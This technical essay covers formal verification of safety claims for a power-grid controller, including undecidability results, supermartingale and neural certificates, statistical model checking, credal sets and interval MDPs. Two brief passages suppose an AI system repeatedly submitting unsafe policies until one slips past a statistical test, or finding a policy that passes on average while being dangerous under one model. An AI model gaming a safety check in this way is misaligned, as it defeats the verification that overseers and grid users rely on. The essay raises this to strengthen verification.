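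A real controller doesn't see the complete state of the grid. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by giving the controller observations that may fit several states. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold when there is no time limit. It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether every policy keeps the probability of a blackout ever occurring below a given threshold. With a time limit, the question is decidable because there are finitely many sequences of observations, but their number grows exponentially with the time limit.

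This result is less damaging for guaranteed safe AI than it may seem, because a verifier usually receives one particular policy. If that policy has finite memory, it and the POMDP together form an ordinary finite Markov chain. Claims about every policy are harder to check, but assuming the controller can observe the full state still gives a valid upper bound on its risk.

The bound can be loose. Suppose strain comes in two equally likely kinds that the controller can't tell apart, drawn afresh each time the grid becomes strained. Starting reserve plants carries a 0.02 risk of a blackout under the first kind and none under the second. Disconnecting customers carries no risk under the first and a 0.02 risk under the second. The grid recovers with probability 0.90 in every case. No such controller can exceed an average risk of 0.01 per strained hour, or 0.1 over the grid's lifetime. A controller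 that could see the kind of strain could reach 0.2 by always choosing the riskier action. A limit of 0.15 therefore holds for every real controller but fails the simplified check.

Nested formulas can cause undecidability even when the state is fully observable. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* cites an earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every finite MDP and every PCTL formula, whether some policy makes the formula true. In that result, the inner operators refer to the policy the controller follows. Under the usual reading for MDPs, each operator instead quantifies over all policies separately. Formulas are then easy to check, but this is a different problem from whether a single policy makes the whole formula true.

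Exact checking is also impossible in general for systems with continuous quantities. A system with two real-valued variables and simple rules can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide everything about its long-run behaviour. Engineers can approximate such a system with a finite MDP by dividing each variable's range into intervals and bounding the error. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. The result is often an interval MDP, because the error bounds give only a range for each transition probability.

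### Checking a model and searching for one

Checking whether the grid satisfies a formula is model checking, where the user supplies both the formula and the model. Satisfiability is a different problem, in which the user supplies only the formula and asks whether some Markov chain, of any size, makes it true.

The search can't be confined to finite chains. For example, the formula P>0 [G (¬blackout ∧ P>0 [F blackout])] requires a positive probability that the grid never blacks out, even though a blackout always remains possible. No finite chain can satisfy this, because the probability of a blackout within some fixed number of steps would never fall below a positive minimum, so a blackout would eventually occur with probability 1. An infinite chain can satisfy the formula if the grid keeps getting safer. If the risk is 1/4 in the first year and halves every year after that, the probability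 that the grid never blacks out is about 0.58.

In *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, Chodil and Kučera (2025) proved that no algorithm can decide PCTL satisfiability, after researchers had tried to find one for about 30 years. Their 2024 paper had already announced the result for both finite and unrestricted chains, but in 2025 they credited earlier work only with the finite case and gave a new proof for the unrestricted case.

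The proof uses PCTL formulas to simulate a simple computer with counters. A pair of probabilities in each state encodes a whole number, and a formula forces these numbers to go up and down as the counters would. The formula has a model exactly when the computer can return to a certain instruction infinitely often. Deciding whether a PCTL formula has a model is therefore harder than the halting problem, even for formulas that use only F and G.

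One consequence is that no complete set of proof rules for PCTL can exist. Another is that a regulator who replaces one specification with another has no general way to check that every model that meets the new one also meets the old one. That check amounts to asking whether "new and not old" is satisfiable, and no algorithm answers this for all PCTL formulas. The regulator can still compare the two on any particular finite model. Chodil and Kučera also list decidable fragments, including formulas whose only thresholds are "=0", ">0", "=1" and "<1", but a specification with a 3% limit on blackouts isn't in that fragment.

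### Supermartingale certificates

The four numbers used to prove that the grid's lifetime blackout risk is at most 0.1 form a supermartingale certificate. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. The numbers are 0.1 for normal and strained, 0 for shutdown and 1 for blackout. A normal grid starts at 0.1, so its expected value after k hours is at most 0.1 for every k. Because blackout has value 1 and no state has a negative value, the probability of a blackout by hour k is no greater than this expected value, so it is also at most 0.1.

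The constraints of the linear programme for the MDP are the same inequalities, with one for each action. Any numbers that satisfy them form a certificate that covers every policy, and solving the programme finds the tightest one. For example, if normal and strained both get 0.12, the average after a strained hour is 0.90 × 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.118, which is below 0.12 and so low enough to prove a limit of 0.12. If both get 0.09, the average is 0.091, which is above 0.09, so the check fails.

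Certificates become more useful when a program can't list the states. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 on the real line. Each step adds a number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1, and the walk stops moving if it ever passes 100. The function e^(1.5x) works as a certificate. At any position up to 100, its average after one step is about 0.985 times its current value, which a single integral is enough to check for all of these infinitely many positions. The probability of ever passing 100 is therefore at most e^(4.5)/e^(150), or about 10⁻⁶³.

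Earlier certificates could prove probability thresholds for reachability and similar properties, or prove that an LTL formula holds with probability 1. Henzinger and colleagues introduced the first certificate that can prove a probability threshold for any LTL formula on a system with infinitely many states. To find a certificate, their program writes down a polynomial with unknown coefficients and uses a constraint solver to find their values. This search requires systems with polynomial rules, and their experiments cover only variants of random walks.

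### Neural networks as certificates

A polynomial may be too simple for a complicated system, so researchers also train neural networks to serve as certificates. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that, with probability at least ρ, a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state. The certificate is a function V that is never negative and meets three conditions:

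- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected next value is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

On the grid, let shutdown be the target, blackout the unsafe state and ρ = 0.89, so that 1/(1 − ρ) is about 9.09. The values 1 for normal, 0.992 for strained, 0 for shutdown and 9.1 for blackout meet all three conditions. The expected next value is 0.9992 from normal and 0.991 from strained. This steady fall in expected value rules out running forever. Reaching a blackout from normal would require the value to rise from 1 to 9.1, which has a probability of at most 0.11. This type of certificate can't quite prove the true probability of 0.9, because the expected value could not then fall as required.

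For a continuous system, one program trains the network on sampled states and another tries to verify it. When the verifier finds states that break a condition, the training program adds them to its data and retrains the network. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) verifies the conditions at a finite set of points and covers the states in between with a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function can change. The larger this constant is, the more points the verifier needs.

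This takes more computation when the probability ρ is high. For ρ = 0.999999, the certificate must rise steeply, from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only needs to rise from 0 to 13.8, and compute tighter Lipschitz constants. Their tests used networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons for both the policy and the certificate. Training also adjusts the policy, so the guarantee applies to the final policy, which may differ from the one the engineers supplied.

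| System | State variables | Highest ρ verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 0.999999 | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 0.999999 | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 400 seconds |

Without the two improvements, the same program verified the pendulum only at a probability of 0.8, in 721 seconds. A preliminary test with four state variables reached 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but in only 5 of 10 attempts. The probabilities are impressive, but the systems are very small. A model of a national grid would have thousands of variables, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

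Work from 2026 tries to avoid both searching for a certificate and checking it. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) avoids verifying neural networks because the available methods handle only simple architectures. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) obtain certificates from reinforcement learning, which already estimates a value function, the expected discounted reward from each state. They prove that the value function of a policy that satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 can be turned into a certificate for that formula, given a suitable reward and some conditions on how quickly the system makes progress.

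For example, discounted rewards can show that the grid eventually stops running. The reward is 1 for every hour in shutdown or blackout, with a discount factor of 0.9. A stopped grid is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, a strained one 1.46 and a normal one 0.69. Subtracting these values from 10 gives gaps of 0, 8.54 and 9.31. The expected gap an hour later is 9.23 from normal and 8.38 from strained, so the gap shrinks on average until the grid stops. Since the gap can't fall below 0, the grid stops with probability 1.

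Abate and colleagues tested the method only on small finite MDPs, where they could compute the value function exactly and compare the verdicts with those of an established model checker. In a large continuous system, reinforcement learning gives only an approximate value function, which may fail the check even when the policy is safe. Their certificates also prove only that something happens with probability 1, so they can't yet express a 3% limit on the probability of a blackout.

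The best evidence that neural certificates can compete with conventional tools comes from hardware verification, where the specifications contain no probabilities. Giacobbe and colleagues trained networks whose output must fall every time a run makes progress towards violating an LTL formula. Because the output can't fall forever, no run can violate the formula. On 194 verification problems, with equal time limits of up to five hours, their method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC and 11% more than the leading commercial tool.

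### Statistical model checking and the question of trust

If a program can simulate a model, statistical model checking can estimate the probability that a formula holds by running the simulation many times and counting how often it does. The estimate comes with a margin of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs are enough to estimate the probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ that the error is larger. For example, 2.65 million simulated days are enough to estimate the grid's daily blackout risk to within 0.001 with 99% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so a model with a trillion states needs no more runs than one with four, although each run may take longer.

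*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies the same approach to two measures of severity, quantiles and conditional value at risk. It uses the DKW inequality, which bounds the error of an entire estimated distribution at once. With 10,000 simulated days and 95% confidence, the estimated probability of a loss of at most x is off by no more than 0.014, whatever x is. This is enough to show that the 95% quantile of the grid's daily loss is 10.

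Rare events take many more runs to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a single failure. Claims without a time limit are also hard to check by sampling, because a run that hasn't yet led to a blackout might still do so. Sampling also needs a fixed policy, so it can't establish that a limit holds for every policy of an MDP, because there are far too many to try.

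A statistical test is also less reliable when an AI system searches for a policy that passes. Suppose the test wrongly accepts an unsafe policy 1% of the time. If the system submits 100 unsafe policies, at least one passes with probability 0.63. Lowering this error rate, δ, from 0.01 to one in a million remedies the problem and only raises the number of runs from 2.6 million to 7.3 million. But to choose δ, the testers need to know roughly how many policies the system might submit. Certificates don't have this problem, because a valid certificate is a proof regardless of how many attempts came before it.

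| Method | What a positive result establishes | What people must trust besides the model and the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking | The formula holds | The whole model checker and its arithmetic |
| Certificate | The formula holds | The program that checks the certificate |
| Statistical model checking | The formula probably holds, with a stated chance of error | The simulator, its random numbers and the count of attempts |

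A negative result from exact checking means that the formula is false in the model, and the program can usually show which policy or states are responsible. A failed search for a certificate, however, doesn't show whether the formula is true or false.

Ammann expects neural certificates to cover systems where a conventional proof is infeasible, but checking them can take more than the small program that ARIA's plan relies on. A few lines of code can check the grid's four numbers. The verifier that Badings and colleagues built is much larger because it has to bound the behaviour of two neural networks across a continuous space. It also runs on a graphics processor with floating-point numbers, so a fully rigorous proof would have to account for rounding errors. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid this problem by converting their networks to whole-number arithmetic before the check, so the solver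 checks the exact function that serves as the certificate.

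## Claims that must hold for every distribution in a set

All the calculations so far used exact transition probabilities, including a 0.01 chance that a strained hour ends in a blackout. Blackouts are rare, so an operator's records may contain too few of them to support such a precise figure. Suppose the engineers can defend only a range from 0.005 to 0.02. They still know that a strained grid recovers with probability 0.90, and it shuts down with the remaining probability. They can require the specification to hold for every value in the range.

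### Credal sets and their bounds

The strained row of the table now stands for a set of distributions, one for each blackout probability q from 0.005 to 0.02. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A closed set includes its limits, so the distributions for q = 0.005 and q = 0.02 both belong to this one. A convex set includes every weighted average of its members.

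A credal set K gives bounds instead of single numbers:

- The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of K gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.
- The lower expectation of a quantity, such as a loss, is the smallest average value that it has under any member of K, and the upper expectation is the largest.

The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. For example, the upper probability of a blackout in the hour after a strained hour is 0.02, so the lower probability of avoiding one is 0.98.

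Over its first 24 hours, the grid is under strain for 1.915 hours on average, whatever the value of q. The 24-hour blackout risk is therefore 1.915q, which is between 0.0096 and 0.0383. If a shutdown counts as a loss of 10 units and a blackout as a loss of 100, the expected loss is between 2.8 and 5.4.

These bounds can also be read as betting prices. The lower expectation is the most someone would pay for a bet, and the upper expectation is the least they would sell it for. For a ticket that pays £1,000 if the grid blacks out within a day, these prices are £9.60 and £38.30. Someone with an exact probability would buy and sell at the same price.

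A range can reflect two kinds of ignorance. The equipment may have a definite failure rate that nobody has measured, or the evidence may not support any single probability, as with an unprecedented market crash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the statistician Peter Walley stressed this difference. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who used the term "credal set", argued that people can fully understand their own beliefs and still have good reason not to give an exact probability. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that an exact judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

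The bounds on each risk don't show how the risks vary together across the set. On the grid, a higher blackout risk always means a lower shutdown risk, and the probability that the grid stops for either reason within 24 hours is 0.192 for every q. Adding the two upper probabilities, 0.038 and 0.182, gives 0.220, so a limit of 0.2 on stopping would appear to fail even though every distribution in the set meets it. A verifier should therefore calculate with the whole set and take bounds only at the end.

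### Three possible verdicts

With exact probabilities, a threshold claim is either true or false, but with a credal set it can also be undetermined, meaning that it holds for some distributions in the set and fails for others. The claim that the grid's 24-hour blackout risk is at most 0.05 holds for every q in the range, and the claim that the risk is at most 0.005 fails for every q. The claim that the risk is at most 0.03 is undetermined because it holds for q up to about 0.0157 and fails above that.

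Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006) point out in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties* that when a formula does not hold for every member of such a set, its negation may not hold for every member either. An operator who wants permission to run the grid has to show that the limit holds for every member, while an investigator who wants to show that the operator broke the limit has to show that it fails for every member. Neither can do so with the present range, but better data could settle the question, for instance by lowering the top of the range to 0.015.

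### One unknown value, or a new one at every step

Suppose someone tosses a coin of completely unknown bias twice. If heads has the same probability p on both tosses, the two results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If p can change between tosses, it could be 1 for the first and 0 for the second, in which case the results would certainly differ.

Sen and colleagues give both readings for Markov chains whose transition probabilities lie in intervals. In the fixed reading, the environment picks one chain from the set at the start and keeps it. In the re-chosen reading, it picks again before every step.

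When a probability is chosen again at each step, the choice may also depend on earlier results. Suppose a coin's probability of heads always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If it is the same for two tosses, the results differ with probability at most 0.5. If each toss has its own value, chosen without regard to the other result, the maximum is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the second value can depend on the first result, it can be 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, which raises the maximum to 0.6. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Model Checking with Markov Models Semantics*, Termine calls the condition behind the 0.52 strong independence and the looser condition behind the 0.6 epistemic irrelevance. He adopts epistemic irrelevance for Markov chains but notes that the choice doesn't affect the quantities he computes, such as the probability of reaching a set of states.

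The grid's 24-hour blackout risk has the same bounds on the fixed and re-chosen readings, because 0.02 is the worst value in every strained hour. The two readings give different bounds when the worst value changes from one step to the next. For example, suppose a normal grid becomes strained in any given hour with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. If the value is fixed, the probability that the grid first becomes strained in the second hour is at most 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. If the value is re-chosen each hour, it can be 0.05 in the first hour and 0.15 in the second, which raises the maximum to 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425.

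The fixed reading suits a manufacturing defect in the circuit breakers, while the re-chosen reading suits weather or an attacker. The re-chosen reading lets the environment pick the same value every time, so an upper limit on one probability that holds on this reading also holds on the fixed one. The re-chosen reading is also usually easier to check, so it is a sensible default when engineers are unsure. But it rules out learning about q. A thousand strained hours without a blackout would be no evidence about the next hour, because the environment could still pick 0.02.

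### Temporal logic on imprecise models

In *Model checking for imprecise Markov chains*, Troffaes and Škulj (2013) keep the grammar of PCTL, except for the "until" operator without a time limit, but change the meaning of its probability operator. A formula such as P≤0.03 [F≤24 blackout] holds only if the whole interval from the lower to the upper probability lies within the stated limit. To find the upper probability, a program works backwards from the last hour and, at each step, uses the distribution in the set that gives the highest average. Choosing the distribution again at each step corresponds to the re-chosen reading.

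Their logic has only two truth values, so an undetermined claim counts as false. In their four-state example, one state reaches a target within six steps with probability between 0.48 and 0.87, so it meets a requirement of at least 0.4. Another state reaches it with probability between 0.14 and 0.59, so it may meet the requirement, but their algorithm treats it as failing.

Treating undetermined claims as false is cautious only if the formula has no negation. On the grid, P>0.03 [F≤24 blackout] is false because the interval from 0.0096 to 0.0383 isn't entirely above 0.03. Its negation, ¬P>0.03 [F≤24 blackout], is therefore true, even though the risk could be 0.0383. As on an MDP, anyone who wants a safety limit has to write P≤0.03 rather than negate P>0.03.

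A program can preserve the third verdict, undetermined, in nested formulas by tracking two sets of states: those that certainly satisfy a subformula and those that possibly do. For example, a requirement might be that, with probability at least 0.95, the grid spends the next 24 hours avoiding any state whose next-hour blackout risk exceeds 0.015. The normal and shutdown states are certainly acceptable, and the strained state is possibly acceptable. The grid stays within the normal and shutdown states with probability 0.08, or up to 0.990 if the strained state is also allowed. The required 0.95 lies between these numbers, so the verdict is undetermined.

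Another difficulty is that a formula with two probability operators can fail when each operator is evaluated at its own worst case, even if every fixed q satisfies the formula. Suppose the requirement is that, over 24 hours, either the blackout risk is at most 0.03 or the shutdown risk is at most 0.165. The blackout limit holds for q up to 0.0157 and the shutdown limit holds for q from 0.0138 upwards, so every fixed q meets at least one of them. But the separate worst cases are a blackout risk of 0.038 and a shutdown risk of 0.182. Both limits are exceeded, so the formula fails, although no single chain has both risks. Sen and colleagues note that their two interpretations can disagree whenever a formula has at least two probability operators, even if neither is inside the other. Their fixed interpretation evaluates the entire formula on one chain at a time, which avoids both this problem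 and the one with negation.

Termine's logic has separate operators for lower and upper probabilities, so an author can write each verdict as a formula. The limit of 0.03 holds throughout the set if the upper probability is at most 0.03, and it fails throughout if the lower probability is above 0.03. It is undetermined if the lower probability is at most 0.03 and the upper probability is above 0.03. The separate operators make formulas longer, but they show which bound each threshold applies to.

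### Averaging over the models instead

A Bayesian would give each possible model a weight, average over the models, and change the weights as evidence arrives. Suppose the engineers consider only the two ends of the range and give weight 0.8 to q = 0.005 and 0.2 to q = 0.02.

| Claim about the 24-hour blackout risk | Risk | At most 0.03? |
|---|---|---|
| Under q = 0.005 | 0.0096 | yes |
| Under q = 0.02 | 0.0383 | no |
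| Bayesian average | 0.0153 | yes |
| Over the whole credal set | 0.0096 to 0.0383 | undetermined |

The average is the better number when there is good evidence for the weights. If four fifths of all circuit breakers come from a reliable batch and nobody can tell the batches apart, then 0.0153 is the proportion of grids that will black out in a day. A worst-case claim would ignore this information. The average can also be updated with observations. If engineers observe several grids with the same equipment and the first to stop does so through a blackout, the two models become equally likely and the average risk rises to 0.0239. If the next one to stop also blacks out, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the average rises to 0.0326, which no longer passes.

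However, a policy can meet the limit on average and still be dangerous under one model. The grid would meet the limit with any weight up to 0.71 on the worse model. With a weight of 0.2, another policy could meet it with a risk of 0.15 under that model and no risk under the other. An AI system searching for a policy that meets the limit might find one like this. If 100 grids use the same equipment, they also share the risk. The average implies about 1.5 blackouts on the first day, but there is a 20% chance that the expected number is 3.8.

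There may also be no good evidence for the weights. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows why somebody might treat known and unknown probabilities differently. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Judging each bet by its lower probability fits both, since red has 1/3 and blue has 0, while "blue or yellow" has 2/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/3.

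The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some experiments found this pattern less common than researchers usually assume. It also describes a rival explanation, which is that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage. The experiment therefore makes the worst-case rule understandable, but it doesn't show that the rule is right for a power grid.

Bengio and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They start with Bayesian weights on a set of theories, one of which they assume to be true, and derive a bound on the probability of harm under the true theory. The bound relies on a supermartingale, like the certificates described earlier. As data arrive, the inverse of the true theory's weight never rises in expectation. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times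 its starting value.

A verifier can use this to discard models safely. On the grid, the smaller starting weight is 0.2. With δ = 0.05, the probability is at least 0.95 that the true model's weight never falls below 0.01. The verifier can keep every model whose weight is at least 0.0099 and report the highest risk among them. At first it keeps both models and reports 0.0383. Hours in which a strained grid recovers don't change the weights, because both models give recovery a probability of 0.90. After 19 safe shutdowns and no blackouts, the riskier model's weight falls to 0.0095, so the verifier discards it and reports 0.0096.

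The result is a worst-case claim over a set chosen by evidence, which protects more strongly than an average does. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no cut-off. This bound is the largest product of a theory's weight and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's starting weight. If the worse model is true, the bound for the grid is 0.77 before any data arrive, which is too loose to be useful.

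Both bounds depend on the true theory being in the original set. Suppose the true value of q is 0.01, but the engineers consider only 0.005 and 0.02. A tenth of stops will be blackouts, compared with a twentieth if q were 0.005 and a fifth if it were 0.02. In the long run this evidence favours 0.005, so the weight on 0.02 almost certainly shrinks towards 0. The verifier would eventually report a risk of 0.0096 when the true risk is 0.0192. Including the whole range from 0.005 to 0.02 in the set, or spreading Bayesian weights over that range, would avoid this error. Neither would help if the recovery probability of 0.90 were also wrong.

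### The price of caution and the choice of the set

A worst-case claim can be so cautious that no useful system satisfies it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing human behaviour by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check each one. They have a good reason for using a set, since they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. But if the set includes an operator who deliberately cuts the power, the upper probability of a blackout is 1 under every policy. Somebody has to decide which behaviours are too unlikely to include, because the set can't represent a behaviour as possible but unlikely.

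The choice of the set can also be arbitrary. The grid meets the limit of 0.03 if the top of the range for q is 0.015, but the verdict is undetermined if the top is 0.016. Few engineers could justify choosing one of these numbers over the other. Critics of exact probabilities ask why a belief should be 0.75 rather than 0.7497, and the same question applies to the ends of an interval. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) argues that degrees of belief are often vague, and that exact and imprecise probabilities represent two different aspects of them. On that view, replacing a number with an interval still requires judgement.

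A Bayesian verdict also changes at a threshold, here a weight of 0.71 on the worse model, but a credal set's assumption is easier to examine. An engineer can try to refute the claim that the blackout probability never exceeds 0.015, because it is about equipment, whereas a weight of 0.71 is a claim about how strongly somebody should believe in a model. The operator should publish the verdict along with the value at which it changes, here 0.0157, so that readers can see how much depends on the chosen range.

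Requiring the set to be convex can make a claim more cautious. It makes no difference when the claim is a single threshold on risk, because the risk under a mixture of two models lies between their separate risks. Singh and colleagues show that convexity does matter for some rules with several requirements. They study a regulator who sees only samples of an AI system's behaviour and wants to design licences that attract every compliant provider and no others. They prove that such licences exist only if the distributions of evidence that count as non-compliant form a credal set.

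Suppose a rule requires an error rate below 10% in each of two groups. One model has error rates of 0% and 16%, and another has 16% and 0%, so both fail. A provider that picks one of them at random for each case has an error rate of 8% in both groups and passes. A regulator can prevent this by treating every mixture of failing models as failing, but this also excludes an honest provider whose single model has an error rate of 8% in each group.

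### What infra-Bayesianism adds

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making under Knightian uncertainty that Vanessa Kosoy developed with a co-author who writes as Diffractor. Its hypotheses differ from credal sets in that each member combines a probability distribution μ with a scale factor λ and an offset b (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). A member gives a reward f the value λE[f] + b, where E[f] is the average of f under μ. Like the worst-case rule for credal sets, the theory judges a policy by its lower expected reward, which is the smallest value that any member gives it.

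The scale and offset change what happens when new information arrives. The standard rule for a credal set updates each distribution separately, which can make a person abandon a plan for no good reason. Suppose somebody betting on Ellsberg's urn prefers "blue or yellow", which has a guaranteed probability of 2/3, to "red or yellow". They then learn that the marble isn't yellow. The urn might contain no blue marbles, so the worst-case probability of blue is now 0, while red has probability at least 1/3. Under the worst-case rule, they should therefore switch to red. But both bets would have paid out on yellow, so ruling yellow out shouldn't change which one is better.

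The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by storing the reward from the excluded branch in the offset. If the urn contains y yellow marbles, the bet on yellow contributes an offset of y/90. The bet on blue is then worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90 = 2/3 whatever y is, while the bet on red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which can be as low as 1/3.

| Bet | Worst-case value before the news | After updating each distribution separately | After the infra-Bayesian update |
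|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Infra-Bayesianism also allows weighted and unweighted uncertainty in the same hypothesis. Suppose the grid is equally likely to have old equipment, with q = 0.005, or new equipment, with q anywhere between 0.005 and 0.02. The worst case is taken only over the new equipment's range of q, so the highest 24-hour blackout risk is 0.5 × 0.0096 + 0.5 × 0.0383, or about 0.024. If every hypothesis has a single member and all the uncertainty has weights, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

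These additions matter less for a specification that a verifier checks once before deployment. The verifier evaluates complete runs from the start, so a credal set and a bound on an expectation are enough. The offset becomes important if the system replans during a run and the new plans must agree with its initial guarantee.

The theory also covers environments that respond to a policy itself as well as to its actions. For example, electricity traders might study a grid controller's rule and plan around it. In the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI, a world model takes a state and an action but not the policy, so it can't represent this dependence directly. Engineers would have to include the traders' expectations in the state or allow for every response the traders might make.

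Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret (shortfall from the best policy) than classical agents. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a box contains a million dollars only if a highly accurate predictor expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars behind. The agent took only the box, the policy with the highest expected reward.

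The regret comparison shows that the method works as intended, but the comparison favours an agent designed for the worst case. The results also come from problems without states, where no action affects the situation the agent faces next. The implementation would need extending to control even the four-state grid.

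## What can be checked when probabilities are only bounded

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability instead of an exact value. Algorithms for ordinary MDPs can handle this with one extra calculation, provided the environment may choose new probabilities within the bounds at every step. They must find the worst distribution the bounds allow before averaging over the possible next states.

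### Finding the worst distribution

Suppose the engineers are unsure about recovery as well as blackouts. A strained grid now recovers with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 and blacks out with a probability between 0.005 and 0.02, which leaves between 0.03 and 0.145 for a shutdown. Robust value iteration starts, like the ordinary kind, with a risk of 1 for the blackout state and 0 for the others. Once the normal state has a positive risk, each update of the strained state works like this:

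1. Rank the possible next states by their current risk, which puts blackout first, then normal, then shutdown.
2. Give each of them its lower bound. This uses up 0.005 + 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.885 of the probability.
3. Hand out the remaining 0.115 from the top of the ranking. Blackout takes 0.015 and normal takes 0.10, which brings both to their upper bounds and leaves nothing more for shutdown.
4. Average the current risks with the resulting probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03.

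The risks of the normal and strained states both converge to 0.4. A high recovery rate increases the lifetime risk because it sends the grid back for more strained hours when it might have shut down safely. Combining the highest blackout rate with the lowest recovery rate, which an engineer might have expected to be the worst case, gives a lifetime risk of only 0.02/0.15, or about 0.13.

Haddad and Pekergin, in *Using Stochastic Comparison for Efficient Model Checking of Uncertain Markov Chains*, use the same kind of filling rule to find the highest and lowest probability of entering a set of states in one step. The rule takes much less work than checking every corner of the set of distributions. Some corner is always a worst case, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states. For one example with 21 next states, a formula in *Automata-Theoretic Verification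 of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3.9 million corners, while the filling rule only has to sort 21 numbers.

Deciding when to stop is harder than finding the worst distribution. Interval iteration computes lower and upper estimates and stops when they meet, but it can run forever on an interval MDP. Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which the lower estimate settles at 0.1 while the upper one stays at 1. They force the two to meet by multiplying the upper estimates by a factor slightly below 1 in every round. The program then returns the lower estimate, so it never overstates the probability of success that a policy can guarantee.

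### One certificate for the whole set

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) states that, for a certificate to give a valid upper bound for an ordinary MDP, a round of value iteration must not raise any of its numbers. For an interval MDP, the round includes a search for the worst distribution, so the condition must hold for every distribution the intervals allow.

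In the grid example, a strained grid recovers with probability exactly 0.90 and blacks out with probability q, which is at most 0.02. The certificate assigns 0.2 to normal and strained, 0 to shutdown and 1 to blackout. The average value after a normal hour is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2. After a strained hour it is 0.90 × 0.2 + q = 0.18 + q, which is at most 0.2 for every allowed q. The certificate therefore proves that the probability of an eventual blackout is at most 0.2 for all these values of q. The bound also holds if the environment changes q every hour in response to what has happened, because no allowed value makes the average rise.

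The checker can confirm a bound on the worst average without trusting the program that found the worst distribution. In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, Puggelli, Li and colleagues replace the search for that distribution with its dual, a minimisation problem. Every candidate solution to the dual gives a number at least as large as the worst average, so a solver can attach one candidate to the certificate and the checker only has to multiply and add. For the grid with uncertain recovery, the upper bounds on the probabilities are enough. If normal and strained both have the value 0.4, recovery contributes at most 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 and a blackout at most 0.02, so the average after a strained hour is at most 0.4.

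### Which questions have fast algorithms

The first complexity results for PCTL on interval Markov chains left a large gap between the upper and lower bounds. In 2006, Sen and colleagues proved that these formulas can be checked using memory polynomial in the size of the input, though this may take exponential time, whether the environment fixes the probabilities once or chooses them again at every step. For fixed probabilities, they also proved the problem NP-hard and coNP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. They found no comparable evidence of hardness for re-chosen probabilities, but their method built an ordinary MDP of exponential size.

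*Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger, 2008) showed that model checking with re-chosen probabilities is in coNP, so whenever a formula fails, there is a short proof of the failure that a program can check quickly. The result also covers an extension of PCTL that can express claims about events that recur forever. For fixed probabilities, the paper extended the limit on memory to this larger logic but did not lower it.

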